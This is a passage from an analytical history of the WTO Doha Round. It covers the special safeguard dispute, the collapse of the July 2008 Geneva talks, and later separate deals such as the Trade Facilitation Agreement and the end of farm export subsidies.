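| Limit on the extra duty | Problematic months in which the safeguard was effective |
|---|---|
| No further limit | 27% |
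| 50 percentage points | 23% |
| 25 percentage points | 15% |
| 25% of the bound tariff | 6% |
| Pre-Doha bound tariff as the ceiling | 2% |

Under the pre-Doha ceiling, the safeguard was completely ineffective for China and the Philippines. This is the best evidence for the G33's claim that a safeguard under that ceiling would be useless. Allowing duties to exceed the ceiling by 15 points would have helped, but probably not much, since even 25 points was enough in only 15% of the problematic months.

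The test is very demanding, however. In about 40% of the problematic months, closing the gap completely would have taken an extra duty of more than 50%, and in 16% of them more than 200%. Gaps that large suggest that domestic prices were high for long-standing reasons, such as other trade barriers or differences in quality, and a temporary duty is not meant to remove those. Montemayor also left out the duty's effect on import volumes and prices, and warned that the findings were indicative rather than conclusive.

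In the same data, cumulative imports exceeded the base by more than 10% in 15.7% of all months, by more than 30% in 11.3% and by more than 50% in 8.3%. Raising the trigger from 110% to Lamy's 140% would therefore have removed roughly a third to a half of the qualifying months. That is a substantial loss for importers, but surges big enough to meet the higher trigger were not rare.

The price test may have been a bigger obstacle. Hertel and colleagues cite a South Centre finding that more than 85% of import surges occur without a fall in import prices. A government that could act only when prices were falling could not have used the safeguard in most surges, which made the condition unacceptable to the G33. Hertel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. If import prices were not falling, they argued, the surge probably had a domestic cause, such as a bad harvest, and a duty would only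 have made food more expensive. Which view is right depends on whether the safeguard is meant to protect farmers' sales or to protect farmers from low prices. The figure also concerns import prices, while the December test used domestic prices, so it does not show exactly how many surges that test would have excluded.

The South Centre thought each of the December conditions made the safeguard less useful: the trigger, the limits on duties and tariff lines, the price test and the compulsory breaks between uses. A country would have had to meet all of them at once. Another South Centre (2009) paper notes that the main December draft also kept the pre-Doha tariff as the general ceiling. Falconer put the possible exceptions in a separate document.

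### How much the ceiling mattered

Montemayor found that the ceiling made the safeguard almost useless. In simulations by Hertel and colleagues, however, China was the only developing region it affected, because in the others the ordinary tariff plus the safeguard duty stayed below the bound rate.

Hertel and colleagues start from applied tariffs, which usually leave plenty of room for an extra duty below the bound rate. Montemayor instead assumes that the country already charges the full bound tariff and asks what the safeguard would add. Together, the studies suggest that most developing countries did not need the SSM as long as their applied tariffs were low, since they could raise them to the bound rate at any time without giving a reason. Countries with little or no such room would have gained almost nothing from a safeguard capped at the old bound rate.

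China was the clearest example of a country without such room. India's position varied by product. Its bound farm tariffs were on average almost three times as high as its applied ones, so for many products it could have raised tariffs in response to an import surge without a safeguard. But growers of crops with low bound tariffs would have had little protection. India wanted the safeguard for a limited number of products, while the Americans worried about how it might be used across all developing countries, which together account for about two-thirds of world farm production.

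In July both sides accepted a limit on the number of products, which should have made these two concerns easier to reconcile. But they could not agree on how often or by how much a country might exceed its ceiling until they had settled when it could do so. In *Report to the Trade Negotiations Committee*, Falconer (2008) wrote that the seven ministers had found no common ground on when to allow it.

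### What ministers had discussed beforehand

Wolfe concluded in 2009 that the main cause of the breakdown was inadequate analysis of how the safeguard would work and what it would do. Ministers had never discussed its principles before July 2008. They had agreed in Hong Kong that developing countries would have a safeguard with volume and price triggers, "with precise arrangements to be further defined", and had left the details to officials. According to the WTO's *Chairperson's texts 2008* (2008), officials spent roughly 240 hours negotiating on agriculture between September 2007 and July 2008. Ministers then received one of the most technical parts of the draft only days before they met.

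Falconer, the chairman, however, insisted in his August report that the impasse was political rather than technical, and that the divide had existed since at least Hong Kong. Some members would allow tariffs above the pre-Doha ceilings only on strict terms, while others saw no point in a safeguard that could not exceed them.

Wolfe's and Falconer's accounts are compatible. Ministers had never decided what the safeguard was for. If it was meant to soften the Doha Round's tariff cuts, the pre-Doha tariff was a sensible limit, because a country in difficulty could return to the tariff it had started with. If it was meant to protect poor farmers from any import surge, that limit was arbitrary, because a surge can do just as much harm to growers of a crop whose tariff has not been cut. In July, ministers faced this political choice as a choice between 110% and 140%.

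Better analysis could still have helped them. In 2001 India had itself proposed a safeguard modelled on the SSG, with triggers based on import shares. Baldwin found no sign in the chairmen's drafts that the United States or other exporters had ever challenged a trigger based on volume alone, even when India's position was more flexible. The "demonstrable harm" version would have partly corrected the fault, since experts judging the harm would probably have considered the imports' market share. India reportedly said it could accept this version, but the United States rejected it as a mechanism for disrupting trade.

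By December, after consulting small groups of delegations, Falconer reported "genuine progress" but no agreement on duties above the ceiling. The lower trigger had come down to 120%, and the remedies for high-tariff products were larger than in the Friday package. Delegations were still far apart on whether a country should have to pause after using the safeguard repeatedly. The issue mattered most for perishable seasonal crops, because even a four-month duty could cover an exporter's whole selling season.

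## The nine days in Geneva, 21 to 29 July 2008

Lamy wanted ministers to settle the farm and industrial modalities within about a week, so that members could then write out their tariff schedules, finish the other subjects and close the round by the end of 2008. The WTO's *The July 2008 package* calls the meeting a "stepping stone" to that end. On 10 July Lamy told a House of Lords committee that the odds of success were about 65% (UK Parliament, *Select Committee on European Union Minutes of Evidence*, 2008). He thought waiting was also risky, because a new American administration would need much of 2009 to review the talks and the round might freeze for two or three years. He reminded the committee that the round could finish only when members agreed on each of its 20 topics, and joked that any statistician would put the odds of getting anywhere by this method at nil.

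### Three forums

About 70 trade ministers came to Geneva, but most of them did little negotiating. The fullest account of the private talks is Blustein's *The Nine-Day Misadventure of the Most Favored Nations*. Blustein, a journalist at the Brookings Institution, wrote it in December 2008 after interviewing senior participants, several of whom shared their notes. The talks took place in three nested forums.

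| Forum | Who took part | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Negotiations Committee | All 152 members | Heard reports and statements at informal morning sessions; any package had to come before a formal session |
| Green Room | 30 to 40 ministers, including coalition coordinators | Discussed the draft texts, usually later in the day |
| The seven | United States, EU, Japan, Australia, India, Brazil and China | Did most of the bargaining from 23 July |

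On Monday 21 July the ministers in the Green Room mostly repeated known positions. Third World Network reported that they went through nine issues the next day, including cotton. Schwab announced the $15 billion ceiling on American farm subsidies that day, on condition that others made concessions, but nobody did. Nath was absent because he had gone back to Delhi for a confidence vote that threatened to bring down the Indian government. He returned to Geneva on Wednesday.

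By then Lamy had cancelled Wednesday's Green Room and promised consultations in small groups. He convened only one group, the seven. He reasoned that the wider membership had no hope of agreeing until the most influential members did, and he promised to take any agreement among the seven to everyone else. India asked him to add Indonesia, the coordinator of the G33, but he did not.

The other ministers now had little to do. According to *Behind the July failure of the WTO's Doha talks* (Khor, 2008), nobody had published a list of the Green Room's members or explained how Lamy's office chose them. But the main coalitions did have spokesmen there. *Differences over special safeguard mechanism cause Geneva meeting to collapse* (Agence Europe, 2008) mentions Switzerland as speaking for the G10 farm importers, Indonesia for the G33, and Kenya and Egypt for the African countries. The seven included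 none of these countries and no other African country.

On Thursday morning Switzerland opened the full committee meeting with a bitter complaint, and African countries also objected. The South Centre compares the scene with Seattle in 1999, when African and Caribbean ministers shut out of the Green Room declared that they would not join a consensus they had not helped negotiate. Under the consensus rule they could make the same threat in 2008. Lamy met the coordinators of the developing-country groups at one o'clock and promised them a Green Room meeting that evening.

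The South Centre argues that adding Indonesia or an African country to the seven would not have solved the problem, and that every interested member should have had a seat, though it accepts that this might have slowed the talks. The seven could not agree, so a larger group would probably not have done better that week. But keeping the group small meant that ministers outside it could not trade their acceptance of one part of the package for changes to another. They could only wait for a finished text and then accept it or object.

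The seven made no progress on Thursday either. In the Green Room that evening, the Canadian minister asked each of them whether they seriously thought a deal was possible, and demanded a road map from Lamy by midnight on Friday. Lamy reportedly gave the package an even chance at best. He then met each of the seven ministers privately, and by eight o'clock the next morning he had lowered his estimate to 15%.

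### The Friday package

Lamy decided to propose his own compromise. He drew it up that morning with Falconer and Stephenson, who chaired the farm and industrial talks, and Bruce Gosper, the Australian ambassador who chaired the General Council. They meant the page of figures to be accepted or rejected as a whole, and to spread the burden as fairly as possible among the main participants. Lamy gave it to the seven at half past twelve.

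Each minister disliked something in the package. Mandelson thought it would open developing countries' industrial markets too little. Celso Amorim of Brazil and Chen Deming of China thought the ceiling on American subsidies was too high. Chen also could not tell whether the wording on sectorals obliged China to take part, and he said any such obligation would be unacceptable. But the package had its intended effect on Amorim, who added, "As a package, I can swallow it."

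According to Blustein, Nath said "I reject everything" and got up to leave. Lamy and the others persuaded him to sit down again, but he told them that his silence would be his contribution. His main objection was to the safeguard, which he said India could never use on those terms. Ismail cites a press report that Lamy had suggested a trigger of 120% of normal imports on Thursday night and raised it to 140% by Friday. Blustein writes that Lamy thought 140% was the lowest trigger the United States and Australia would accept.

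Lamy's one-page text let developing countries exempt 5% of their farm tariff lines from any cut as special products. This was close to what India had asked for, and Schwab told Nath that he had won. The South Centre viewed the offer less favourably because the exempt lines belonged to a group, covering 12% of all farm lines, whose tariffs had to fall by 11% on average. The rest of the group, 7% of all farm lines, would therefore have needed average cuts of about 19%.

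Schwab could then either let Nath walk out and take the blame, or accept the page and risk India keeping its gains and asking for more. She accepted it "as a package", but named several points on which the deal might still fail. In particular, China would have to open certain farm and industrial markets.

She told the seven, "Pull one thread and it all unravels," and Amorim also warned against changing the page. The United States reportedly repeated the point in the Green Room that evening, saying that if agreement on any element failed, members would have to start again. The warning was fair, since each minister had accepted some lines of the page for the sake of others. It also put pressure on India, which could not reopen the safeguard without appearing to wreck the round, but it left no room to change the line that India was least able to accept.

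The WTO's spokesman, Keith Rockwell, gave the public a much more cheerful account. On Friday afternoon he reported "very encouraging signs" from the seven, and after the Green Room met he spoke of overwhelming support. Khor says officials also presented the page to the Green Room as the work of the seven, which implied that India supported it.

India had not accepted the page, and according to Khor, delegates understood this all along. Rockwell conceded on Friday evening that India was not among the supporters. Nath told the G33 on Saturday that he had objected and tried to leave, and on Monday the Americans themselves said India had rejected the package immediately. Nath's later silence was not consent, because he had already said no and the seven had no power to decide.

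### The weekend

American lobbyists had copies of the page by Friday evening. At ten the next morning they met a few congressional aides in the lobby of the Hotel President Wilson. Bob Stallman, the president of the American Farm Bureau, complained that the draft texts had offered too little access to foreign markets and that Lamy's page made this worse. Frank Vargo of the National Association of Manufacturers estimated that industrial tariffs in large markets such as Brazil would fall by only about a tenth over some nine years. He could not support the package unless China joined the sectorals. One farm lobbyist hoped the talks would collapse.

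Later that day an aide to the senior Republican on the Senate Agriculture Committee told Schwab's team that Congress would reject the deal if nobody in American business liked it, and asked whether it wouldn't be better to walk away in Geneva. According to Blustein, Max Baucus, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, gave Schwab a similar message by phone on Sunday. She asked them to be patient while she pursued the conditions she had set on Friday.

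Her officials were already trying to meet those conditions at the Chinese mission. They asked China to keep cotton, wheat and corn off its list of special products, and to join sectoral agreements on chemicals and machinery. A lower Chinese tariff on cotton, then 40% on most imports, might have softened American growers' opposition to losing subsidies. The Chinese refused. They had about ten million cotton farmers, most of them very poor, and had promised their chemical and machinery industries no further tariff cuts after those China made to join the WTO.

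The Americans were thus using the package as its defenders recommend, seeking a gain on one subject to offset a loss on another. They wanted China to give up choices that Lamy's figures allowed, though they did not ask to change the figures themselves. Accepting the package would therefore require China to concede more than it would have on Friday.

India's position improved on Sunday 27 July, when the coordinators of the G33, the African Group, the African, Caribbean and Pacific countries and the small and vulnerable economies issued a joint statement on special products and the safeguard. They rejected Lamy's terms and proposed a much lower trigger and higher duties. The groups had about a hundred members between them. The press had been portraying Nath as the one man holding up the deal, but the South Centre reports that the mood changed at once.

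The statement's hundred signatures made India's refusal much easier to keep up. Legally, India could have blocked a consensus without the statement, but it would have had to bear the pressure alone, and President Bush had already telephoned the Indian prime minister. The signatures did not show that all developing countries agreed. The South Centre notes that before the meeting, some of the sharpest disagreement over the safeguard was reportedly between developing countries that exported food and those that feared imports.

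That evening's Green Room went well, perhaps because ministers avoided the subjects that divided them most. Scoop's *WTO Mini-Ministerial Ends in Collapse* (2008), a collection of press reports, records progress on bananas and other tropical products. Rockwell said three main issues remained: the safeguard, cotton and the sectorals.

### Monday and Tuesday

On the morning of Monday 28 July, David Shark, the deputy head of the American mission, told the full membership that India and China had put the round in "the gravest jeopardy". He said India had rejected the package at once and China had "walked away from it". Sun Zhenyu, the Chinese ambassador, replied by comparing China's proposed industrial tariff cuts with an American subsidy ceiling well above what the United States actually spent. He said the talks would make no progress if rich countries protected everything they considered sensitive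 and kept threatening developing countries.

Blustein found almost no neutral participants who accepted the charge against China, because Chen had stated his objection to compulsory sectorals when he first saw the page. He thinks the United States could more fairly be accused of walking away, since it accepted the page and then insisted on Chinese concessions. But Schwab had also stated her conditions on Friday, so by the same standard she had not broken her word either. Both had accepted the page conditionally, and by Sunday it was clear that their conditions were incompatible.

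The seven spent most of Monday on the safeguard because they thought nothing else could be settled first. Lamy's team tried a new text without the numbers. Under this text, which the South Centre reproduces in full, a developing country could impose a safeguard duty when imports caused "demonstrable harm" to its food security, livelihood security and rural development needs. Normal growth in trade was not enough to justify a duty. The duty had to be in proportion to the harm and could last no more than a year. Any member could ask a permanent group of experts to review the measure and give a binding decision within 60 days, with no appeal.

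This text did not clearly favour India. Khor points out that a country would have had to wait for the harm that a special safeguard was supposed to prevent, and that the review would be faster than an ordinary WTO dispute. The South Centre doubted that poor countries could prove in time that imports had caused the damage. Nath still agreed to use the text as a basis for negotiation. Schwab's advisers urged her to refuse, and she told Lamy that it was "a total open door for abuse". Without fixed limits, an exporter would have depended entirely on the experts, and might have faced a duty for up to 60 days before they struck it down.

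Schwab also worried that if the other six united behind a text she could not win support for at home, the United States would be blamed for the collapse. According to witnesses, she swore at Lamy and said that she would not be trapped. By Monday night a smaller group had formed within the seven. Schwab, Mandelson, Amorim and the Australian minister, Simon Crean, negotiated in Lamy's office while Akira Amari, the Japanese minister, waited outside for hours. When Lamy came out after midnight, Amari shouted at him.

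On Tuesday 29 July officials of the seven tried once more, with a two-tier draft by the EU's chief farm negotiator, Jean-Luc Demarty, that allowed a larger duty for a larger import surge. Nath said that the officials agreed on a new draft and that Schwab alone rejected it. But according to Blustein, the Americans, Australians, Indians and Chinese all rejected Demarty's text, and Schwab then refused Lamy's plea to try again with other figures.

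Ministers who had booked hotels for five days had been going home since the weekend, and those still in Geneva were losing patience. Schwab told Lamy that the talks were over. Lamy choked up as he told the Green Room that afternoon, and Amorim was among those who asked for one more day. At seven o'clock Lamy informed the full membership, without opening the floor for statements.

### What was left the next day

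When the members met formally on 30 July, many wanted to save what the ministers had settled. Two days after Shark's attack on India and China, Schwab said in USTR's *Statement of Ambassador Susan C. Schwab before the WTO Trade Negotiations Committee* (2008) that this was not a time for name calling. But nobody could say with authority what the ministers had settled. The WTO continued to list the 10 July draft as its latest farm text because members had not agreed on the complete package.

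A deal on bananas shows how the single undertaking worked. During the meeting, the EU had agreed with the United States and eleven Latin American exporters to lower its banana tariff from €176 a tonne to €114 by 2016, which would have ended a dispute going back to the early 1990s. Raja (2008) reported in *Trade* that the EU declared the deal void on 31 July, arguing that it had agreed to the cut as part of the modalities, which were never concluded. The Latin Americans insisted that the deal did not depend on them.

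While it lasted, the banana deal satisfied eleven exporters, but it also gave other countries a reason to block the larger package, which covered goods as different as tractors and cotton. Former European colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific stood to lose part of their advantage in the European market. Suriname's trade minister hinted that this might make it difficult to accept the modalities, and Cameroon later said much the same.

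### Eighteen topics out of twenty

Lamy gave the best-known summary of the meeting, saying that members had agreed on 18 of 20 topics and failed on the 19th, the safeguard (UN News, *Collapse of Doha round of global trade talks disappointing, says Ban*, 2008). The WTO (2008) described a narrower gap, with members stuck only on import surges where the duty would exceed the old tariff ceilings.

These topics came from a list of things to do in July and were not the 20 that Lamy had shown to the House of Lords, which covered the whole round. Khor (2008) reports in *Trade* that Lamy gave a different tally on the evening of the collapse, with 23 of 25 items settled. Even if members had settled the whole July list, they would still have had to negotiate the rules on dumping and fisheries subsidies, among other things. Intellectual property also remained open. Ministers discussed geographical names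 and the patenting of genetic resources throughout the week, but these issues never reached full negotiations, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Possibility of TRIPS Changes Washes Away With Collapse of WTO Talks* (2008).

Agreement on the 18 was also conditional. In his report of 12 August, Stephenson wrote that support for the industrial figures depended on the farm talks, and that many members accepted them only as a package. He recorded that one member, evidently Argentina, rejected the package outright. Argentina's ambassador replied that others had objected too. Blustein writes that South Africa and Venezuela also held out on industrial tariffs.

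Blustein concludes that the meeting fell far short of a consensus. He writes that India's opposition was firmer than people thought, and that American farm groups, manufacturers and leading members of Congress also opposed the package. Some of his informants had an interest in blaming Washington, and lobbyists have good reason to sound dissatisfied before a deal is final. American negotiators believed that with time they could have won over the farm groups. But Blustein's account of the lobbyists' meeting is specific and fits the change in Schwab's conduct after the weekend.

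His reading is the more convincing. Lamy was counting subjects on which ministers in Geneva had stopped objecting, and under the single undertaking they could do so without committing themselves as long as one subject remained open. The seven had put the safeguard first, so only India and the United States had to show how much they would concede. Argentina never had to decide whether to block the industrial tariffs, and Congress never had to vote. Settling the safeguard would have exposed these other refusals, and some might have proved just as firm.

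Cotton is the best example. Ministers discussed it briefly on the second day and never seriously negotiated it. One ambassador said that when African delegates raised the subject, others told them constructive talks were going on in parallel. Lamy explained that cotton depended on limits for other subsidies, which members had yet to adjust, and that he could not force anyone to negotiate. Cotton would have come up next if the seven had settled the safeguard. The United States would then have had to offer to cut support for its cotton growers by more than 70%, despite its new farm law.

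Blustein's account of the weekend counts partly against the suspicion that the Americans let the talks fail over the safeguard to avoid negotiating on cotton. Officials planning a breakdown would hardly have spent two days asking China for help with cotton. Once China had refused, though, the Americans had nothing to offer their growers in the cotton talks, and failure over India's safeguard became the less embarrassing outcome. They therefore had a motive from Monday onwards, but nobody has produced direct evidence that they acted on it.

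### The attempt to recall ministers

Officials from the seven met again in September and failed to agree on the safeguard. The financial crisis then gave the round another chance. In November the leaders of the other G20, the group of large economies, met in Washington, pledged to resist protectionism and told their trade ministers to complete the modalities by the end of the year. Lamy prepared to call ministers back to Geneva in mid-December, and on 6 December the chairmen issued new drafts.

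The opposition in Washington was now public. On 2 December the leaders of both parties on the congressional trade committees wrote to President Bush that the deal would provide "little if any new market access for U.S. goods" and that they strongly doubted a ministerial meeting made sense. The main farm and industry associations had sent a similar letter. Falling crop prices made American farmers even less willing to give up subsidies, and the sectorals and the safeguard were as contentious as before. On 12 December Lamy told members that he would not call the ministers back because the risk of another failure was too high.

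## How the package was given up and taken apart, 2008 to 2026

Members kept negotiating after December 2008, but by the spring of 2011 those talks had failed as well. Lamy then looked for a smaller deal that ministers could still accept. He chose the demands of the least developed countries, the poorest members. They had been waiting for other members to act on promises made at the 2005 Hong Kong conference.

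### The small package of 2011

On 31 May 2011 Lamy sorted the Doha agenda into three lanes. The fast lane held four items for the poorest countries: duty-free and quota-free access to other members' markets, simpler rules for proving where a product comes from, a waiver letting members favour these countries' service suppliers, and a "step forward" on cotton. The middle lane was for subjects that might balance those in the fast lane. The slow lane held market access in agriculture, industrial goods and services, along with anti-dumping rules and intellectual property. Lamy wanted results by the ministerial conference that December, under the clause in paragraph 47 that allowed early agreements.

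At the same meeting, the United States said it would not accept duty-free access or an end to its cotton subsidies unless all the major players contributed something too, according to *WTO Members debate December deliverables package* (Raja, 2011). By 22 June Lamy had named five subjects for the middle lane: trade facilitation, farm export subsidies, a mechanism to monitor special treatment for developing countries, and first steps on fisheries subsidies and on environmental goods and services. The EU then wanted to add a freeze on industrial tariffs, Australia suggested rules on the regulation of services, and the African Group raised the problems of countries that import much of their food. Some members also mentioned temporary work abroad, an old Indian demand.

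Brazil's ambassador, Roberto Azevêdo, who later succeeded Lamy as director-general, warned that each addition made the package harder to manage. India feared that the additions would "snowball into an avalanche". The poorest countries said their demands could be agreed separately, and the EU agreed that nobody should ask for concessions in return. But some members insisted that a package for the poorest countries could not pass without the additions. *WTO's Lamy sees paralysis in global trade talks* (Miles, 2011) lists China among those that wanted additions, although in June China had said that any additions should help the core package to pass.

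Lamy gave up on 26 July. The American ambassador, Michael Punke, told members that the discussions had failed because of "redlines and cross-conditionalities", and that governments found it easier to talk about what others could give. He also rejected the idea that ministers had already settled the poorest countries' items in Hong Kong and only needed to carry them out (Punke (2011), *Statement by Ambassador Punke at the World Trade Organization Trade Negotiations Committee*). Members would have had to go well beyond what ministers had decided, and they disagreed on how.

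The single undertaking did not require these links. Paragraph 47 let members take the four items out of the package, and Lamy told them he did not want a second single undertaking inside the first. They linked the items anyway, because each government's consent still had bargaining value. The United States also had a reason to hold back duty-free access and concessions on cotton, which were among the few things it could offer later in exchange for better access to the Chinese, Indian and Brazilian markets.

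In December ministers adopted one of the four items, the services waiver, without the other three. The waiver allowed members to favour suppliers from the poorest countries but did not require them to, which is probably why it needed no concessions in return.

### "Different negotiating approaches"

At that conference, ministers acknowledged that the round was at an impasse and that members were unlikely to conclude all its parts together soon. According to the WTO's *Chairman's Concluding Statement* (2011), they agreed to "more fully explore different negotiating approaches" and to pursue early agreements wherever they could make progress.

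This changed how members worked but left the rule in place. The chairman stressed that the Doha mandate remained "in its entirety" as members had agreed it, and that his statement had no legal force. Many ministers wanted any new approach to respect the single undertaking, and some had strong reservations about plurilateral agreements, which only some members join. Governments that had lost patience with the package could therefore start work on a single subject, even as those that wanted to keep it said that it still existed.

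According to Hoekman (2014), in *The Bali Trade Facilitation Agreement and Rulemaking in the WTO*, the idea behind the new approach was that members should look for smaller deals that made nobody worse off, since they had failed to build a package in which gains on one subject offset losses on another. Many members resisted because they expected the others to take the subjects they liked and leave the rest.

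### Nairobi and the status of the round

Four years later the United States wanted to end the round openly. Two days before ministers met in Nairobi in December 2015, the US Trade Representative, Michael Froman, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the world should "free itself of the strictures of Doha", as *Chronicles of the Doha Wars* recounts. India, the African Group and the least developed countries wanted ministers to reaffirm the Doha mandate, as earlier conferences had done.

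The Nairobi conference ran a day over, and ministers recorded their disagreement in the final declaration. They adopted paragraph 30 of the WTO's *Draft Nairobi Ministerial Declaration* (2015) unchanged, recognising that "many Members reaffirm the Doha Development Agenda" while others "do not reaffirm the Doha mandates". In the next paragraph, they declared that all members were strongly committed to advancing negotiations on the remaining Doha issues, including agriculture, industrial tariffs and services. Some members also wanted to negotiate on new subjects, but ministers decided that launching any such negotiation multilaterally would need the agreement of all members.

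Ministers did not repeal the Doha mandate in Nairobi. The South Centre had argued before the conference that only another ministerial declaration, or a decision of the General Council acting for ministers, could alter a ministerial mandate. Its *Key Substantive and Process Issues Arising from the WTO's Nairobi Ministerial Conference* (2016) concluded that the major trading partners had tried and failed to end the round. On the South Centre's reading, the mandate is still in force, including the single undertaking. The committee that ministers created in Doha to supervise the negotiations still meets, most recently on 30 November 2026.

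In practice the package is dead. Nobody is drafting it, it has no deadline, and some members whose consent it would need have refused to reaffirm its terms. The round stays open because closing it formally is subject to the same consensus rule that helped prevent members from finishing it, and India or the African Group could object.

By then members had been negotiating some subjects separately for several years. The table shows how far those talks had got by the end of November 2026.

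| Subject | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trade facilitation | Agreed in 2013, in force since 2017 | Some members' ratification and some later commitments |
| Farm export subsidies | Ministers agreed to end them in 2015 | Limits on other farm subsidies |
| Fisheries subsidies | First part agreed in 2022, in force since 2025 | Rules on subsidies that lead to overfishing |
| Public food stocks | Temporary protection from legal challenge | A permanent solution |
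| Farm tariffs, domestic farm subsidies and the special safeguard | No agreement | Substantive negotiations |
| Investment facilitation | Text with 131 supporters | Consensus to add it to the WTO's rules |
| Electronic commerce | Text with interim arrangements among its participants | Consensus to add it to the WTO's rules |

### Trade facilitation and the commitments each country chose

Trade facilitation was the only Singapore issue that members had kept in 2004. It covers publishing customs rules, simplifying border formalities, releasing goods faster and similar measures. Neufeld (2014), in *The Long and Winding Road*, a history by a WTO official, describes it as perhaps the least controversial of the four issues. Several members had nevertheless insisted on treating all four together, and some saw the risk that one issue would be held hostage to another as a deliberate bargaining chip.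 Neufeld blames the package only in part, because many governments also doubted that they could afford the reforms, feared that other members would bring legal complaints against them, or thought the benefits would go elsewhere.

Separating trade facilitation from investment and competition removed only the first of these obstacles. The 2004 mandate addressed the fear of costs by tying the extent and timing of each poorer country's commitments to its capacity to carry them out. Under the final agreement, each developing country sorts the provisions into three categories: those it applies from the start (A), those it applies from a later date that it chooses (B), and those it applies from a later date and after receiving outside help (C). A country might publish its customs fees at once, take three years to introduce binding advance rulings on tariffs, and wait for foreign money and training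 before connecting its border agencies electronically. Developed countries had to apply everything as soon as the agreement took effect.

This made consensus easier in a way that the Doha exemptions had not. A developing country could accept the common text and then choose its own dates for implementing it, instead of having to get every other member to agree to an exception in the text. It could also agree to a reform in principle before knowing the full cost.

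The compromise weakened the obligations in the Trade Facilitation Agreement. The economist Michael Finger, whom Hoekman cites, argued that negotiators had once again created the appearance of legal duty without the substance. Countries could accept aid and still not comply, and those that made their commitments conditional on aid could not force anyone to provide it. Hoekman counted about twice as many provisions on what governments "should" do as in the WTO's agreements on customs valuation and import licensing. Retaliation, the usual penalty for non-compliance, does not work well either, because a country that slowed down its own ports would mostly hurt itself.

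Weak enforcement matters less for customs reform than for tariffs or subsidies, because a government that speeds up its customs clearance helps its own importers and exporters even if no other government does the same. Hoekman therefore questions whether the subject belonged in the WTO at all, and repeats a concern that governments may have postponed useful reforms at home to trade them for concessions. Because customs reform is useful without reciprocity, the agreement is a poor model for agriculture. If India could choose when to cut its farm tariffs, the United States would have little reason to limit its own subsidies in return.

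### India's block of July 2014

Ministers approved the agreement in Bali in December 2013 as one of ten decisions, most of them on issues important to developing countries. Another covered public food stocks. The Indian government buys staple crops from farmers at set prices and sells them cheaply to consumers, which risked putting it over its WTO subsidy limit.

The limit was 10% of the value of production, but the method of measuring the subsidy was badly out of date. WTO rules compare the government's buying price with a fixed world price from 1986–88. Suppose that this reference price is $100 a tonne, the present world price is $300, and the government guarantees $250 for 10 million tonnes of a 20-million-tonne crop. Its measured subsidy is

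(250 − 100) × 10 million = $1.5 billion

although the farmers receive less than the world price. At $250 a tonne the crop is worth $5 billion, so the limit is $500 million and the government has broken it three times over. In Bali other members promised not to bring legal complaints against existing programmes of this kind, provided that the government reported on them fully. They set the end of 2017 as the date for a permanent solution. Negotiators call such a promise a peace clause.

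Members still had to adopt a protocol adding the trade facilitation agreement to the WTO's rules, and ministers had set a deadline of 31 July 2014. India, under a government that had taken office in May, refused to adopt it. "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed in the Bali package," its trade minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told the *Financial Times*, according to IPS's *South Stymies North in Global Trade Talks* (2014). India wanted the permanent solution on food stocks by the end of 2014 and wanted to postpone the protocol until then.

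Bolivia, Cuba and Venezuela supported India. The African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific countries also invoked the single undertaking, and the least developed countries complained that members had paid little attention to their part of the Bali package. But these larger groups did not join the refusal. *Azevedo meets group coordinators, positions unchanged on TF protocol* (Raja, 2014) quotes South Africa as reaffirming its commitment to the Bali decisions, including trade facilitation, while criticising the lack of balance in carrying them out.

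Ministers had given the two subjects different deadlines in Bali, and the previous Indian government had agreed to this. India tied them together afterwards, for which it needed only the right to object. It had accepted the agreement itself and expected to benefit from it. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, each country let customs reform through because blocking it would have meant losing its own gain. But a veto can also delay a gain without destroying it. Suppose that trade facilitation is worth 1 point a year to India and 20 points a year to everyone else. In a four-month delay, India loses a third of a point and the others lose nearly seven. India can then hold out for a concession, as long as it expects the others to resume negotiating.

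In *WTO failure on trade facilitation agreement puts question mark over Doha timeline*, on capreform.eu, the agricultural economist Alan Matthews argued that India had a good case but had handled it badly. He thought the fixed reference price made little economic sense and listed several ways to correct it. Yet to his knowledge the Indian government had put forward no proposals of its own since Bali. The G33 introduced one only on 23 July, eight days before the deadline, and it was almost the same as one that other members had resisted before Bali. Matthews predicted that India's strategy would probably be disastrous for its own aims.

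India got a better outcome in November, when it agreed with the United States that the peace clause would last until members adopted a permanent solution and that trade facilitation would go ahead without conditions. According to tralac's *India, US clinch deal on WTO food stocks, trade facilitation impasse*, the two governments had reportedly settled the main points before the July deadline. They had disagreed over whether the clarification of the peace clause should be a decision of the General Council, as India wanted, or only a statement by its chairman. On 27 November the General Council adopted both the clarification and the trade facilitation protocol. Business Standard's *WTO Trade Facilitation pact, food security signed* mentions last-minute objections from Argentina and Pakistan.

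The new target for a permanent solution was the end of 2015. Members missed it and were still planning talks on the subject for January 2027. India had feared that other governments would lose interest in food stocks once trade facilitation was secured, and this has largely happened. But India also had less reason to press for a solution after it obtained protection with no expiry date.

### What the agreement achieved

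The trade facilitation agreement took effect on 22 February 2017, when two-thirds of the 164 members had accepted it. Under the Doha declaration, all results were meant to enter into force together, so this was another departure from the package. The *Ratifications List* of TFAF, the WTO's support facility for the agreement, now has 156 members. By March 2023, according to Just Style's *WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement boosts trade by over 230bn*, members had committed to 76.1% of the obligations.

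Beverelli, Gourevich and colleagues (2023), in *Trade and Welfare Effects of the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement*, estimated that the agreement had raised world trade by 1.17% and world output by 0.12%. They compared trade flows statistically to isolate the effect of the commitments, then put the result into a model of the world economy. In 2015 the WTO had forecast gains of 2.06–2.73% for trade and 0.34–0.54% for output, so the estimated gain in trade was about half the forecast, and the gain in output about a third or less. Two other studies put the increase in trade lower still, at 0.6% and 0.2%.

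Agricultural trade grew by 5%, with the increase concentrated among developing countries that had made commitments. This counts against the fear that the agreement would mainly help rich exporters. It also suggests that countries gained more from carrying out reforms than from the agreement's entry into force. Many had chosen late dates for the harder reforms. Beverelli and colleagues found progress especially slow on advance rulings and on cooperation between border agencies.

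### Export subsidies

In Nairobi ministers agreed to eliminate farm export subsidies. Developed countries were to end most of theirs immediately, and developing countries by the end of 2018, with some longer exceptions. It was the round's most definite result in agriculture, and members had been close to it for a decade. In Hong Kong ministers had set an end date of 2013, but it depended on a package that members never agreed on. Lamy put the subject on his list of extras in 2011, and in Bali members promised only to do their best.

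Ministers adopted the ban two years after the date set in Hong Kong. The single undertaking had clearly delayed this legal commitment, but how much it delayed the reform itself is less certain, since a government may stop paying a subsidy before it gives up the right to pay it.

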